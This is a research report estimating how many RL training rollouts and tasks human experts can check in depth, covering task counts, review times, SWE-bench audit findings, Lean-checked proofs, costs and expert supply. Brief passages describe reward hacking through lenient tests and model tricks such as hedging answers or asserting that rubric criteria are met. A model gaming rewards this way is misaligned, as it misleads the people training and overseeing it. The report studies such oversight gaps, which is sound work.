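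The number of rollouts in MiniMax-M1's training can only be estimated, but two rough estimates both put it in the millions. If the model attempted each of its 165,000 tasks 16 times, as R1-Zero did in one pass, it would have made 2.6 million rollouts. The second estimate uses computing time. MiniMax used 512 GPUs for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU hours, 2.5 times as many as R1-Zero. At the same GPU time per rollout, that would allow 13.5 million rollouts. This estimate is weak because M1's rollouts could eventually run to 80,000 tokens, while its design reduces the computation that long rollouts need.

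Olmo 3's largest model trained for 750 steps before its first release, and Ai2 later continued the run to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1. At DeepSeek's figure of 512 rollouts per step, the run would have used 384,000 rollouts by the first release and 1.18 million by the second. The number of rollouts in a run can therefore triple without anyone adding a task. Ai2 stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, while the model was still improving.

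Other stages of post-training also have examples to check. Before reinforcement learning began, the larger Olmo 3 model trained on 2.25 million prompt-and-answer examples and on up to 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Other models had generated most of these answers.

### Different meanings of a run and a sample

The newer reports are harder to compare because developers now divide their training in different ways. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with its own reinforcement learning run using GRPO. DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learns to match their word probabilities on text the student generates.

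One finished model can therefore depend on several reinforcement learning runs. If DeepSeek had used as many rollouts for each of four specialists as it did for R1-Zero, the total would be about 21 million. The distillation stage adds more outputs, which train the student using the specialists' probabilities and don't need a grader's reward. An expert could check these outputs too, but would also need to look for errors the student had copied from a specialist.

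Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a first stage that mixes many environments, a separate stage for software engineering, and a final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nvidia separated the software engineering tasks because their rollouts were much slower to generate and usually longer, which held up the other tasks.

A "sample" can also be much smaller than a rollout. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) treats each action by an agent, together with the situation in which the agent took it, as one training sample. An agent that takes 64 actions in one attempt produces 64 samples, although the reward can depend on the outcome of the whole attempt. Counted this way, the 128,000 rollouts in the *Tmax* settings could contain up to 8.2 million samples, more than the number of rollouts for R1-Zero. For the same amount of checking, the checked share would be up to 64 times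 lower if calculated from samples instead of rollouts.

### Short answers and long agent tasks

The answer in an OLMo 2 rollout could be at most 2,048 tokens long, or around 1,500 words. The average for its successor, Olmo 3, was 14,628 tokens, or about 11,000 words. Most of Olmo 3's tasks still had short problems and answers that a program could grade. The extra length came mainly from the model's reasoning.

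An agent's attempt at a task includes actions as well as text. In Mehta and Chen's experiments, software engineering tasks had the highest limits, at 250 turns and five hours per attempt. In each turn the model could write up to 32,768 tokens, for example to run a command or edit a file. Attempts in a simulated company, with email, calendars and tickets, could last up to 200 turns and three hours. Tasks that tested whether a model could follow complex instructions required one response and used no tools.

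These limits are maximums, and many attempts finish sooner. They still show why we can't assume that agent training uses as many attempts as mathematics training. If 5.3 million attempts each lasted five hours, they would take about 26.6 million hours, or 3,000 years if a lab ran them one after another. Labs run thousands at once, but each attempt needs its own copy of the software and occupies expensive chips. DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering in R1 because evaluating the attempts took too long.

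Even without tools, generating rollouts is usually the slowest part. In a typical Olmo 3 run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, and updating the model took only 125 of them. The training hardware spent the rest waiting for new rollouts. At that pace, 2,300 steps take nearly four weeks. A lab with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between many short rollouts and fewer long ones. Long rollouts leave fewer to check, but each contains more that could be wrong.

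### Training on fewer tasks

Some runs use a few thousand tasks or fewer. SkyRL-SQL, the database model in Zhu and Kang's comparison, used 600 samples. The simulated tool-use run could have used at most 3,200 distinct tasks in its 200 steps, and a run with the standard *Tmax* settings could have used at most 4,000. If a lab could train a good general model on so few tasks, experts could closely examine every one, but the model would have to improve well beyond the tasks it trained on.

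Mehta and Chen of Surge AI, which sells the kind of data they studied, tested how far such gains spread. They trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on five sets of expert-built tasks, adjusting a small set of added parameters each time, and compared each version with the original model. Some gains carried over. A version trained only on single requests scored 8.3 percentage points higher on a test of longer conversations. Another, trained to answer questions about PDF documents, had a pass rate 8.0 points higher on AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools it had never practised using.

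The document-trained version broke at least one rule in 40.0% of the AutomationBench tasks, up from 34.7% for the original model. The version trained on tool use broke rules less often than the original. Training on documents seems to have taught the model to look up information, which helped in both settings, but not to stay within limits on its actions.

Other gains depended heavily on the test conditions. The coding version improved from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software engineering tasks, but did not improve on the similar SWE-bench Verified. Another version gained 11.2 points on a test of reading professional charts when it had the same tools as in training, but only 0.2 points without them. These results suggest that narrow training can teach useful general habits, but a lab that wants reliable behaviour in many fields probably still needs tasks from many fields.

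### Estimating the numbers for closed labs

The best indirect evidence about closed labs comes from their suppliers. The Verge reported that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run, which is consistent with the size of the open task sets. Labs also generate tasks automatically, so the total could be higher. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would allow 64 or 128 attempts for one success, which suggests groups several times larger than DeepSeek's 16.

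Open reports are a better guide to the number of tasks than to the number or length of rollouts. They show how the methods work and which graders are practical, but the most detailed ones date from 2025 and describe fairly cheap runs. R1-Zero cost $202,000, while OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025. The leading labs can afford more and much longer rollouts, and they probably use them.

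| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tasks | 50,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 | Middle from open reports, the others assumed |
| Rollouts per task over the whole run | 16 | 32 | 64 | Assumed, guided by R1-Zero's 26 to 67 |
| **Total rollouts** | **800,000** | **4.8 million** | **32 million** | |

The rollouts per task include repeated passes through the data, so a group size of 16 and two passes give the middle figure of 32. A large lab could plausibly afford these totals. At the $7.50 that Erdil and colleagues projected for a long agent rollout, the middle total would cost $36 million and the high one $240 million. At R1-Zero's four cents per rollout, 32 million rollouts would cost only about $1.2 million, so a lab that trained mostly on short problems could run many more than that.

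## How long does a deep check take, and what does it still miss?

A deep check of one professional task takes about four expert hours if two people review the work and someone settles their disagreements. It could plausibly take as little as one hour with a single reviewer, or as many as ten if an expert redoes the task before judging the model's version. Even several careful reviewers can miss serious faults. Three developers separately approved each of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI models, yet at least 82 turned out to be faulty.

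### From minutes to weeks

The time depends mostly on how much the reviewer has to read and understand. Mathematics problems with short solutions are among the quickest to check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labellers marked each step of a model's solution as positive, neutral or negative. The marks were meant to catch wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a program that compares only final answers would reward. The labellers saw the correct answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method. In the main phase they stopped at the first wrong step.

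The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or just under 11 labels per solution. Assuming each label took 30 seconds, a solution would take about five minutes and the whole dataset about 6,700 hours. Today's rollouts are much longer. Olmo 3's averaged about 11,000 words, and an expert reading 200 words a minute would need 55 minutes to read one without checking anything.

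Professional work takes even longer to check. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had built from their own work. These professionals averaged 14 years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI asked experts in the same occupation to read the request and any reference files, rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and justify the ranking in detail.

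Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. The difference suggests that later comparisons on the same task go faster because the expert already knows the files. If so, a lab could save time by giving several rollouts of one task to the same expert.

Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, and a first review took 27% as long. A reviewer could check more thoroughly by doing the task independently and comparing the results, but doing the task would take most of a working day. The longest task in the full GDPval set took an estimated 605 hours. If reviewing it also took 27% as long, one reviewer would need about 163 hours, or four working weeks.

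| What one expert does | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a PRM800K solution step by step | About 5 minutes | Assumes 30 seconds a step |
| Compares two long answers quickly | 7 minutes | Recorded |
| Reads an average Olmo 3 rollout once | 55 minutes | Assumes 200 words a minute |
| Compares professional work in GDPval | Over an hour | Recorded |
| Grades a GDPval task for the first time | 109 minutes | Recorded |
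| Does a GDPval task | 404 minutes | Experts' own reports, which other experts reviewed |
| Reviews the longest GDPval task | About 163 hours | Extrapolated |

Patwardhan and colleagues priced the 109-minute review at $86, using median wages for each occupation, and noted that reviewers this experienced probably cost more. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, the same review would cost about $202.

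OpenAI compared seven models on the 220 tasks, with three attempts per model at each task and three experts grading each attempt, for a total of 13,860 comparisons. If the experts made each comparison separately, they spent about 14,000 hours or more, as much as the low estimate for checking an entire training run.

### How often experts agree

Two GDPval experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If there were no ties, two people flipping coins would agree on half.

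A simple model shows what 71% could mean for accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q ≈ 0.82, so each expert would be correct about 82% of the time. If a third expert of the same ability settled the disagreements, the final verdict would be correct about 92% of the time. In about 3% of cases, the first two experts would agree on the wrong verdict, so nobody would call in the third.

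The experts' real accuracy could be higher than their agreement suggests, because they were also judging style and layout, and some comparisons therefore have no right answer. It could also be lower, because experts with similar training may overlook the same errors.

OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In about 29%, the expert judged the work bad or catastrophic. This includes the roughly 3% of ratings where the expert judged it catastrophic, meaning that using it would be harmful or dangerously wrong. Most often, the experts judged the work acceptable but weaker. Many of the comparisons were therefore between two usable pieces of work, so the 71% does not measure how reliably experts catch a dangerous error.

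An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate these experts agreed with them 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. A grader could score well by learning the experts' usual preferences, including their shared mistakes, so the small gap does not mean it finds errors nearly as well as they do. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

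Before joining the main phase of labelling for PRM800K, each labeller marked 30 test solutions and had to agree with OpenAI's researchers on at least 75% of them. OpenAI then mixed further test problems into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

Paid labelling time does not always produce useful checks. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels but trained on only about 800,000, leaving out those used for quality control and those from solutions the labeller could not finish. In a short first phase, Lightman and colleagues also found that labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions.

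### Coding tasks that passed three reviews

SWE-bench Verified is drawn from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the bug but not the tests used to grade its fix. Labs train models on similar tasks, such as those DeepSeek took from GitHub, so faults like those reviewers missed here could also affect training.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first screening, in which 93 Python developers examined 1,699 tasks, with three developers working separately on each. If each review took an hour, the screening would take about 5,100 hours. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They had time to become familiar with the code if they did not already know the projects.

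The developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible problems, a description that was too vague and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three developers rated either problem 2 or 3, or flagged another major issue. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

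The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because they looked suspicious. Across the whole benchmark, at least 16.4% of tasks are faulty, which would be the rate if none of the other 362 tasks had faults.

In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task was to change how a program draws diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One of these described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked fixes for two others. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

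The first reviewers had looked for these same faults, so their miss rate can be estimated roughly. About 31.7% of the 1,699 tasks passed the screening. If 16.4% of those were faulty, then 5.2% of all the tasks were faulty and got past all three reviewers. Even if every discarded task was also faulty, the faulty tasks that got through make up 7% of all the faulty ones. If each reviewer independently misses a share m of the faulty tasks, all three miss m³ of them. Setting m³ = 0.07 gives m ≈ 0.41, so each reviewer would have missed about two faulty tasks in five.

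The individual miss rate would be higher if OpenAI discarded some good tasks, which it thinks is likely. The rate would be lower if the reviewers tended to miss the same faults, but then adding another reviewer would also help less.

The audit improved on the first screening by using more reviewers and concentrating on tasks that a capable model kept failing. A test that rejects correct solutions is hard to notice in advance because the reviewer has to imagine other ways to solve the problem. A model's repeated attempts provide some of those solutions.

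Choosing tasks by their failures also misses tests that are too lenient, because they let bad solutions pass and the model seems to succeed. These are the tests that make reward hacking easiest. Consistent success doesn't show that strict tests are fair either, because a model may have seen the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and the model correctly recalled it from the project's release notes.

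OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis, and OpenAI investigated further when they disagreed or were unsure. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a separate review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

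| Round of checking | Tasks reviewed | Engineers per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, first screening | 1,699 | 3 | 68.3% discarded |
| SWE-bench Verified, audit | 138 of 500 | At least 6 | 82 faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro, audit | 286 of 731 | 5 | 249 broken |

In this audit, the engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%. People did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so those tasks may include more lenient tests.

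Tests that are too strict can cause training to penalize correct solutions. Suppose a model makes 16 correct attempts at the diagram task, but only one happens to use the name `get_annotation`. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Under GRPO, its advantage is about +3.9, and the advantage of each of the others is about −0.26. Training then rewards the model for guessing or remembering a hidden name and makes the 15 other valid solutions less likely.

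### Research mathematics

New mathematical proofs can take much longer to check than ordinary professional work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of which had gaps in their proofs.

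OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A company representative had said that about half of the results were published without full verification. The average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, far less time than a mathematician might need to check it.

No one has measured how long the whole collection would take to check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. An optimistic estimate for checking the rest is about 17,000 hours, if the other 58% corresponds to about 216 of the 372 problems and two mathematicians each spend 40 hours on every problem. The MIT mathematician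 Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without Lean proofs.

Some proofs take experts far more than two weeks to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*, twelve referees spent four years on it and were still only "99% sure" it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which lasted from 2003 to 2014.

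When a proof is written in Lean, a small and heavily tested program called the kernel checks the reasoning, so the expert can concentrate on whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that translation into Lean can go wrong, in which case a proof that passes may establish a different theorem. For example, if the formal statement includes a condition that no number can meet, any conclusion follows and the theorem is worthless.

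Xataka lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed for any proof checked in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Computers can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs someone who understands the mathematics.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much reading machine checking can save. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with the company's model Claude and published about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to read, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But the statement used a definition that already existed in Lean's shared library and fits on one line. One independent version of Lean's kernel checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Results about newer or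 less familiar objects may need many new definitions, and an expert would have to check each one.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is worth having or whether anyone can understand the accompanying paper. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A lab that wants to reward clear and useful mathematics still needs experts to read the papers.

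### Calculating the hours per check

With several reviewers, the hours per check (h) are:

h = (number of reviewers × hours each) + (share of cases in dispute × hours to settle one)

Suppose two reviewers spend 1.5 hours each on a legal memo. They disagree in half of all cases, and settling a disagreement takes two expert hours. The average expert time per memo is then h = 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 hours.

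The result depends little on how often reviewers disagree. At the 29% disagreement rate in GDPval, the same check would take about 3.6 hours. GDPval's recorded times give a similar total. Two first reviews at 109 minutes each, plus a third review of the same length in 29% of cases, average about 4.2 hours per check.

| Estimate | What the check includes | Hours per check (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One reviewer for an hour | 1 |
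| Middle | Two reviewers for 1.5 hours each, and two hours to settle half of the cases | 4 |
| High | One expert does the task (404 minutes) and then reviews the model's work (109 minutes), and a second reviews it too (109 minutes) | About 10 |

The low estimate includes no protection against one person's mistakes, and the SWE-bench results suggest that such mistakes are common. Having six engineers check each task, as in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, would take nine hours in total at 1.5 hours each, not counting time to settle disagreements. Quality control adds to all three estimates. If a quarter of the work goes to test questions and unfinished reviews, as it did for PRM800K, four hours of useful work require more than five paid hours.

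These estimates are for tasks that take a professional about a day. Short mathematics problems take much less time to check, while a months-long project or a new proof without Lean code could take hundreds of hours.

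## What share of the training signal can be checked in depth?

A large lab's experts can probably do about 45,000 deep checks in one training run, enough to cover about 30% of the tasks or just under 1% of the rollouts. Checking every task in depth would cost about $100 million, which a large lab could afford. Checking every rollout would cost about $3.2 billion and require more experts than the lab could find. They would also finish most of the checks after the model had changed.

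### The base case

Under the middle assumptions, a lab that spends $1 billion a year on human data has about 180,000 expert hours for checking one run, or 3% of the six million hours the whole budget would buy.

| Input or result | Base case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly human-data budget | $1 billion | Reported plan |
| Part that reaches experts | Two thirds | Reported for Mercor |
| Hourly rate | $111 | Reported for Mercor |
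| Part of those hours spent on deep checks in one run | 3% | Assumed |
| **Checking hours (H)** | **180,000** | Calculated |
| Hours per check (h) | 4 | Assumed, guided by GDPval |
| **Deep checks** | **45,000** | Calculated |
| Distinct tasks | 150,000 | Assumed, guided by open models |
| Rollouts per task | 32 | Assumed, guided by DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| **Checked share of tasks** | **30%** | Calculated |
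| **Checked share of rollouts** | **0.9%** | Calculated |

The 45,000 checks could cover 30% of the tasks or just under 1% of the rollouts, but not both. A lab that split the checks equally between tasks and rollouts could cover 15% of the tasks and just under 0.5% of the rollouts.

If the lab spent 10% of its expert hours checking one run instead of 3%, it would have 600,000 hours, enough for 150,000 checks. It could then check every task once, or 3% of the rollouts.

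### How the inputs change the result

The whole calculation fits on one line:

checked share of rollouts = (budget × part reaching experts × part spent on checks in one run) / (hourly rate × hours per check × number of rollouts)

Doubling any quantity in the numerator doubles the share, and doubling any quantity in the denominator halves it. The next table varies the budget, the hours per check and the number of rollouts while keeping the number of tasks at 150,000.

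| Yearly budget | Hours per check | Deep checks | Share of tasks | Share of 4.8 million rollouts | Share of 48 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 360,000 | All, 2.4 times over | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| $1 billion | 4 | 45,000 | 30% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| $1 billion | 40 | 4,500 | 3% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| $100 million | 0.5 | 36,000 | 24% | 0.75% | 0.075% |
| $100 million | 4 | 4,500 | 3% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
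| $100 million | 40 | 450 | 0.3% | 0.009% | 0.0009% |

Half an hour might be enough to check a short mathematics problem, but 40 hours is more realistic for a new proof without Lean code. A lab that moves from office tasks to research problems could therefore lose as much coverage as one that cuts its budget by 90%.

The 3% is the least certain input. It varies fifty-fold, from 0.4% to 20%, between the low and high assumptions about how labs divide their spending. The number of tasks and the hours per check each have a tenfold plausible range, and the hourly rate varies only about twofold.

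Experts could check 0.004% of the rollouts if every input except the budget were at its least favourable value, and could check each rollout twice if every input were at its most favourable. Neither extreme is likely, because eight separate estimates would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

A more useful range allows for errors in the inputs that partly cancel. One way to calculate it is to divide each input's limit by its middle value, take the logarithms of these ratios, and combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. On the unfavourable side, for example, the number of tasks could lower the share by a factor of 3.3 and the hours per check by a factor of 2.5. Combined this way, the eight inputs lower the share by a factor of about 8, compared with more than 200 if we multiply their factors. On the favourable side, they raise it by a factor of about 9.

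This gives a range of about 0.1% to 9% of rollouts and about 4% to 100% of tasks, with hours left over at the high end for tasks. The method assumes the errors are independent, which is only roughly true. For instance, long agent tasks take more time to check, but a lab can't run as many rollouts of them, so those two errors would tend to offset each other.

### What full coverage would cost

By the same figures, a four-hour check costs the lab about $670, or about $167 an hour including the vendor's share.

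| Coverage | Expert hours | Cost | Experts needed for 30 days at six hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 45,000 checks | 180,000 | $30 million | 1,000 |
| Every task once | 600,000 | $100 million | 3,300 |
| Every rollout once | 19.2 million | $3.2 billion | 107,000 |

Checking every task would take a tenth of the yearly budget. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software engineering tasks costing $20,000. A $670 check would add a third to the cost of a $2,000 task and more than quadruple the cost of a $200 one. Vendors' prices include some quality control, so a lab that buys expensive tasks may already be paying for part of this checking.

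Whether the check is worth the money depends partly on how much computing a bad task would waste. Erdil and colleagues estimated that one run uses $480 of computing per task, based on 64 long rollouts. They assumed a lab would use each task five times across its research and production runs, for a total of $2,400. They argue that labs should spend more on each task as computing costs rise, because a poor task wastes that computing.

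Suppose 30% of tasks are faulty, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, and two reviewers together catch 83% of the faults. If a faulty task wastes all $2,400 of its computing, each check saves about $600 on average (0.30 × 0.83 × $2,400), nearly the cost of the check. With 16 rollouts per task instead of 64, the saving falls to about $150. jsd, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, estimates that one run might spend $10 to $1,000 on a hard coding task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. At the bottom of that range, the saving would cover very little of the cost of a check.

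Catching a faulty task saves compute. It can also keep the model from learning something wrong, which the lab may not notice until after release.

Checking every rollout in a single run would cost $3.2 billion, more than three times the yearly human-data budget. That is still only about a sixth of the $19 billion that, according to Barber and Denain, OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The richest labs could conceivably afford it, but they would have more trouble finding 107,000 suitable experts for a month.

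### Why checking tasks goes further

In the base case, the model attempts each task 32 times, so correcting one task corrects the rewards for 32 rollouts. The $670 check costs about $21 per rollout. If the lab uses the task in five similar runs, the cost falls to about $4 per rollout.

The reward formula that Mehta and Chen used for two of their five training sets shows how much one fault can matter. If c is the share of the rubric's criteria that an answer meets, and a is 1 when it meets all of them and 0 otherwise, then:

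reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

Suppose the rubric for the memo about the German tenant has ten criteria, and one of them wrongly requires the memo to say that an email is not a valid objection. A correct memo meets the other nine criteria and gets no bonus, so its reward is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A memo that repeats the outdated law meets all ten and gets 1.0. Training therefore favours the wrong answer every time the model attempts the task. An expert who knows the current law can fix this by changing one line of the rubric, without reading any of the model's memos.

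The software around a task can stay in use even longer. Kourabi and Patel report that labs buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models. Vendors also sell some tasks to several labs, and two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. When a vendor pays for a deep check of a shared task, every lab that buys the task benefits, but they also all train on any fault the vendor misses.

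Labs can reuse a task only until their models get too good at it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a lab might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. An easy task that the next model solves almost every time may therefore be used in only one or two runs, which spreads the work of checking it over fewer rollouts.

### What a check of the task can miss

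A reviewer who checks only the task never sees the model's attempts, so they can't find an exploit that nobody foresaw. Some of the protections in Mehta and Chen's training show how reviewers can prevent tricks that somebody has already imagined or seen. In the chart-reading tasks, an answer that offers two alternative values scores zero, which stops the model from hedging. For written requests, the grading model is instructed not to treat an answer's own claim that it meets a criterion as evidence. The coding tasks block network access, so the model can't look up a solution online.

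Other problems appear only in the outputs. Mehta and Chen's training on complex instructions made the model more cautious about formatting, and it generally followed instructions better. But on one test that required each line to be indented further than the last, its success rate fell from 56.9% to 33.3%. The trained model put the lines in a code block in 48 of 72 attempts, compared with 30 for the original model, and the block's unindented opening and closing marks broke the pattern. This doesn't seem to be reward hacking, and an expert could have approved every training task without expecting it.

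Reading answers can also expose faults in the rubric. GDP.pdf, Surge AI's benchmark of questions about professional documents, has 100 tasks with expert-written criteria. When AI agents audited two models' answers, they judged 49 of the criteria broken and clarified the grading instruction for another 27. With the corrected rubrics, the trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0%. The agents could have made mistakes too, but the size of the change suggests that a rubric's faults can go unnoticed until someone compares it with real answers.

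Developers of RL environments therefore check the same task repeatedly. One founder told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". If each task needed three deep checks, with changes to the grader in between, checking all 150,000 tasks would take 1.8 million hours and cost $300 million, still less than a tenth of the cost of checking every rollout.

A cheaper compromise is to check each task once, along with one of its 32 rollouts. That would cost about $200 million and cover 3% of the rollouts. But if the model cheated in only one of the 32, an expert who picked a rollout at random would have a 3% chance of seeing it.

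### Finding enough experts

The base case needs 1,000 experts working six hours a day for 30 days without a day off. Few people who do this work have that much time for it. In May 2026, Mercor was paying over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 contractors, according to *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million a day* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026). At $111 an hour, that works out to an average of a little over four hours a week per contractor.

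At that pace, one contractor works about 18 hours in 30 days. The base case would take 10,000 contractors, and checking every task would take about 33,000, slightly more than Mercor's active workforce in May. The largest single projects can have more than 5,000 contractors, according to Sacra. At 18 hours each, 5,000 people would supply 90,000 hours, half of what the base case requires.

Mercor now pays out $4 million a day, which buys about 1.1 million hours of work in 30 days across all its customers. The base case would use a sixth of those hours, and checking every task would use more than half. Checking every rollout would take everyone working through Mercor about 18 months.

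A lab could split the work among several vendors or spread it over more than a month. Because it can check tasks before the run starts, it could spread 600,000 hours of checking over six months, which would take only about 560 full-time experts, or 5,500 working at the pace of Mercor's contractors. It can't check rollouts until the model has produced them.

The experts also need to know the right subjects. Harvey LAB, a benchmark that Mercor presents on its website, has 1,749 legal tasks in 24 practice areas. Checking them at four hours each would take about 7,000 hours, or a month's work for 39 lawyers. But if two lawyers must review each task independently, the lab needs at least 48, two for each area. It needs 72 if a third settles disagreements, and most of them won't have a full month's work.

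Some of those lawyers will also cost far more than average. According to PYMNTS, recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. At that rate, a four-hour check costs about $2,400, including the vendor's share.

People in the industry disagree about whether experts are hard to find. Mercor's chief executive says the company can't meet demand, but a founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and controlling quality. They may be talking about different specialties. Both also have commercial reasons to describe the market as they do, since Mercor sells access to experts and environment companies sell finished work.

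Quality control matters because some paid hours involve no human scrutiny. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise the AI's answers, and that a company spokeswoman said Mercor had caught some doing so. If this happened in a tenth of the hours, the base case would fall from 45,000 real checks to 40,500. The lab would lose little coverage, but it would also treat the other 4,500 verdicts as expert judgments when they came from a model.

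### When the verdict arrives too late

At Olmo 3's pace, a lab updates its model about 86 times a day, so an expert's verdict that takes a day applies to a version of the model from about 86 updates earlier.

Mehta and Chen limited the model that generated rollouts to being at most a few versions older than the one in training. Their algorithm corrects for the difference by comparing how likely the two versions are to produce each token. If the older version gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.05, the algorithm multiplies that token's effect on training by the ratio of the two, 0.1. A late verdict on something the model has almost stopped doing therefore changes very little. The algorithm caps the ratio at 4 so that a few old rollouts can't dominate an update.

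Pausing training at each update would let experts check every rollout, but it would make most runs impossibly slow. In the software engineering stage for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), each update used 1,024 rollouts. Checking them all in depth would take about 4,100 hours, or one six-hour day for 683 experts. A one-day wait at each of Olmo 3's 2,300 steps would have added more than six years to the run.

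Human checks fit into training more easily when a lab collects many rollouts between changes to the model. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains a model to plan a robot's actions, collected six attempts at each of 64 starting situations before changing the model. It then used those 384 attempts for several updates before starting another round. If each attempt needed a four-hour check, 256 experts could finish a round in a day. Checking all 2,304 attempts from the first six rounds would take about 9,200 hours and cost $1.5 million.

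This works because the run is small and has few rounds. Waiting a day after each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 650 rounds would have added nearly two years to its training, and checking one round's 8,192 rollouts in a day would have taken about 5,500 experts.

### What a late verdict is still good for

A lab can use an old verdict to repair the task. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training agents, analysed rollouts during reinforcement learning to find reward hacking and gaps in the model's abilities, then used the results to improve the rewards and create new tasks. If an expert finds a fault in a task after the model has made 16 of its 32 attempts, the correction still applies to the remaining 16 and to every later run that uses the task.

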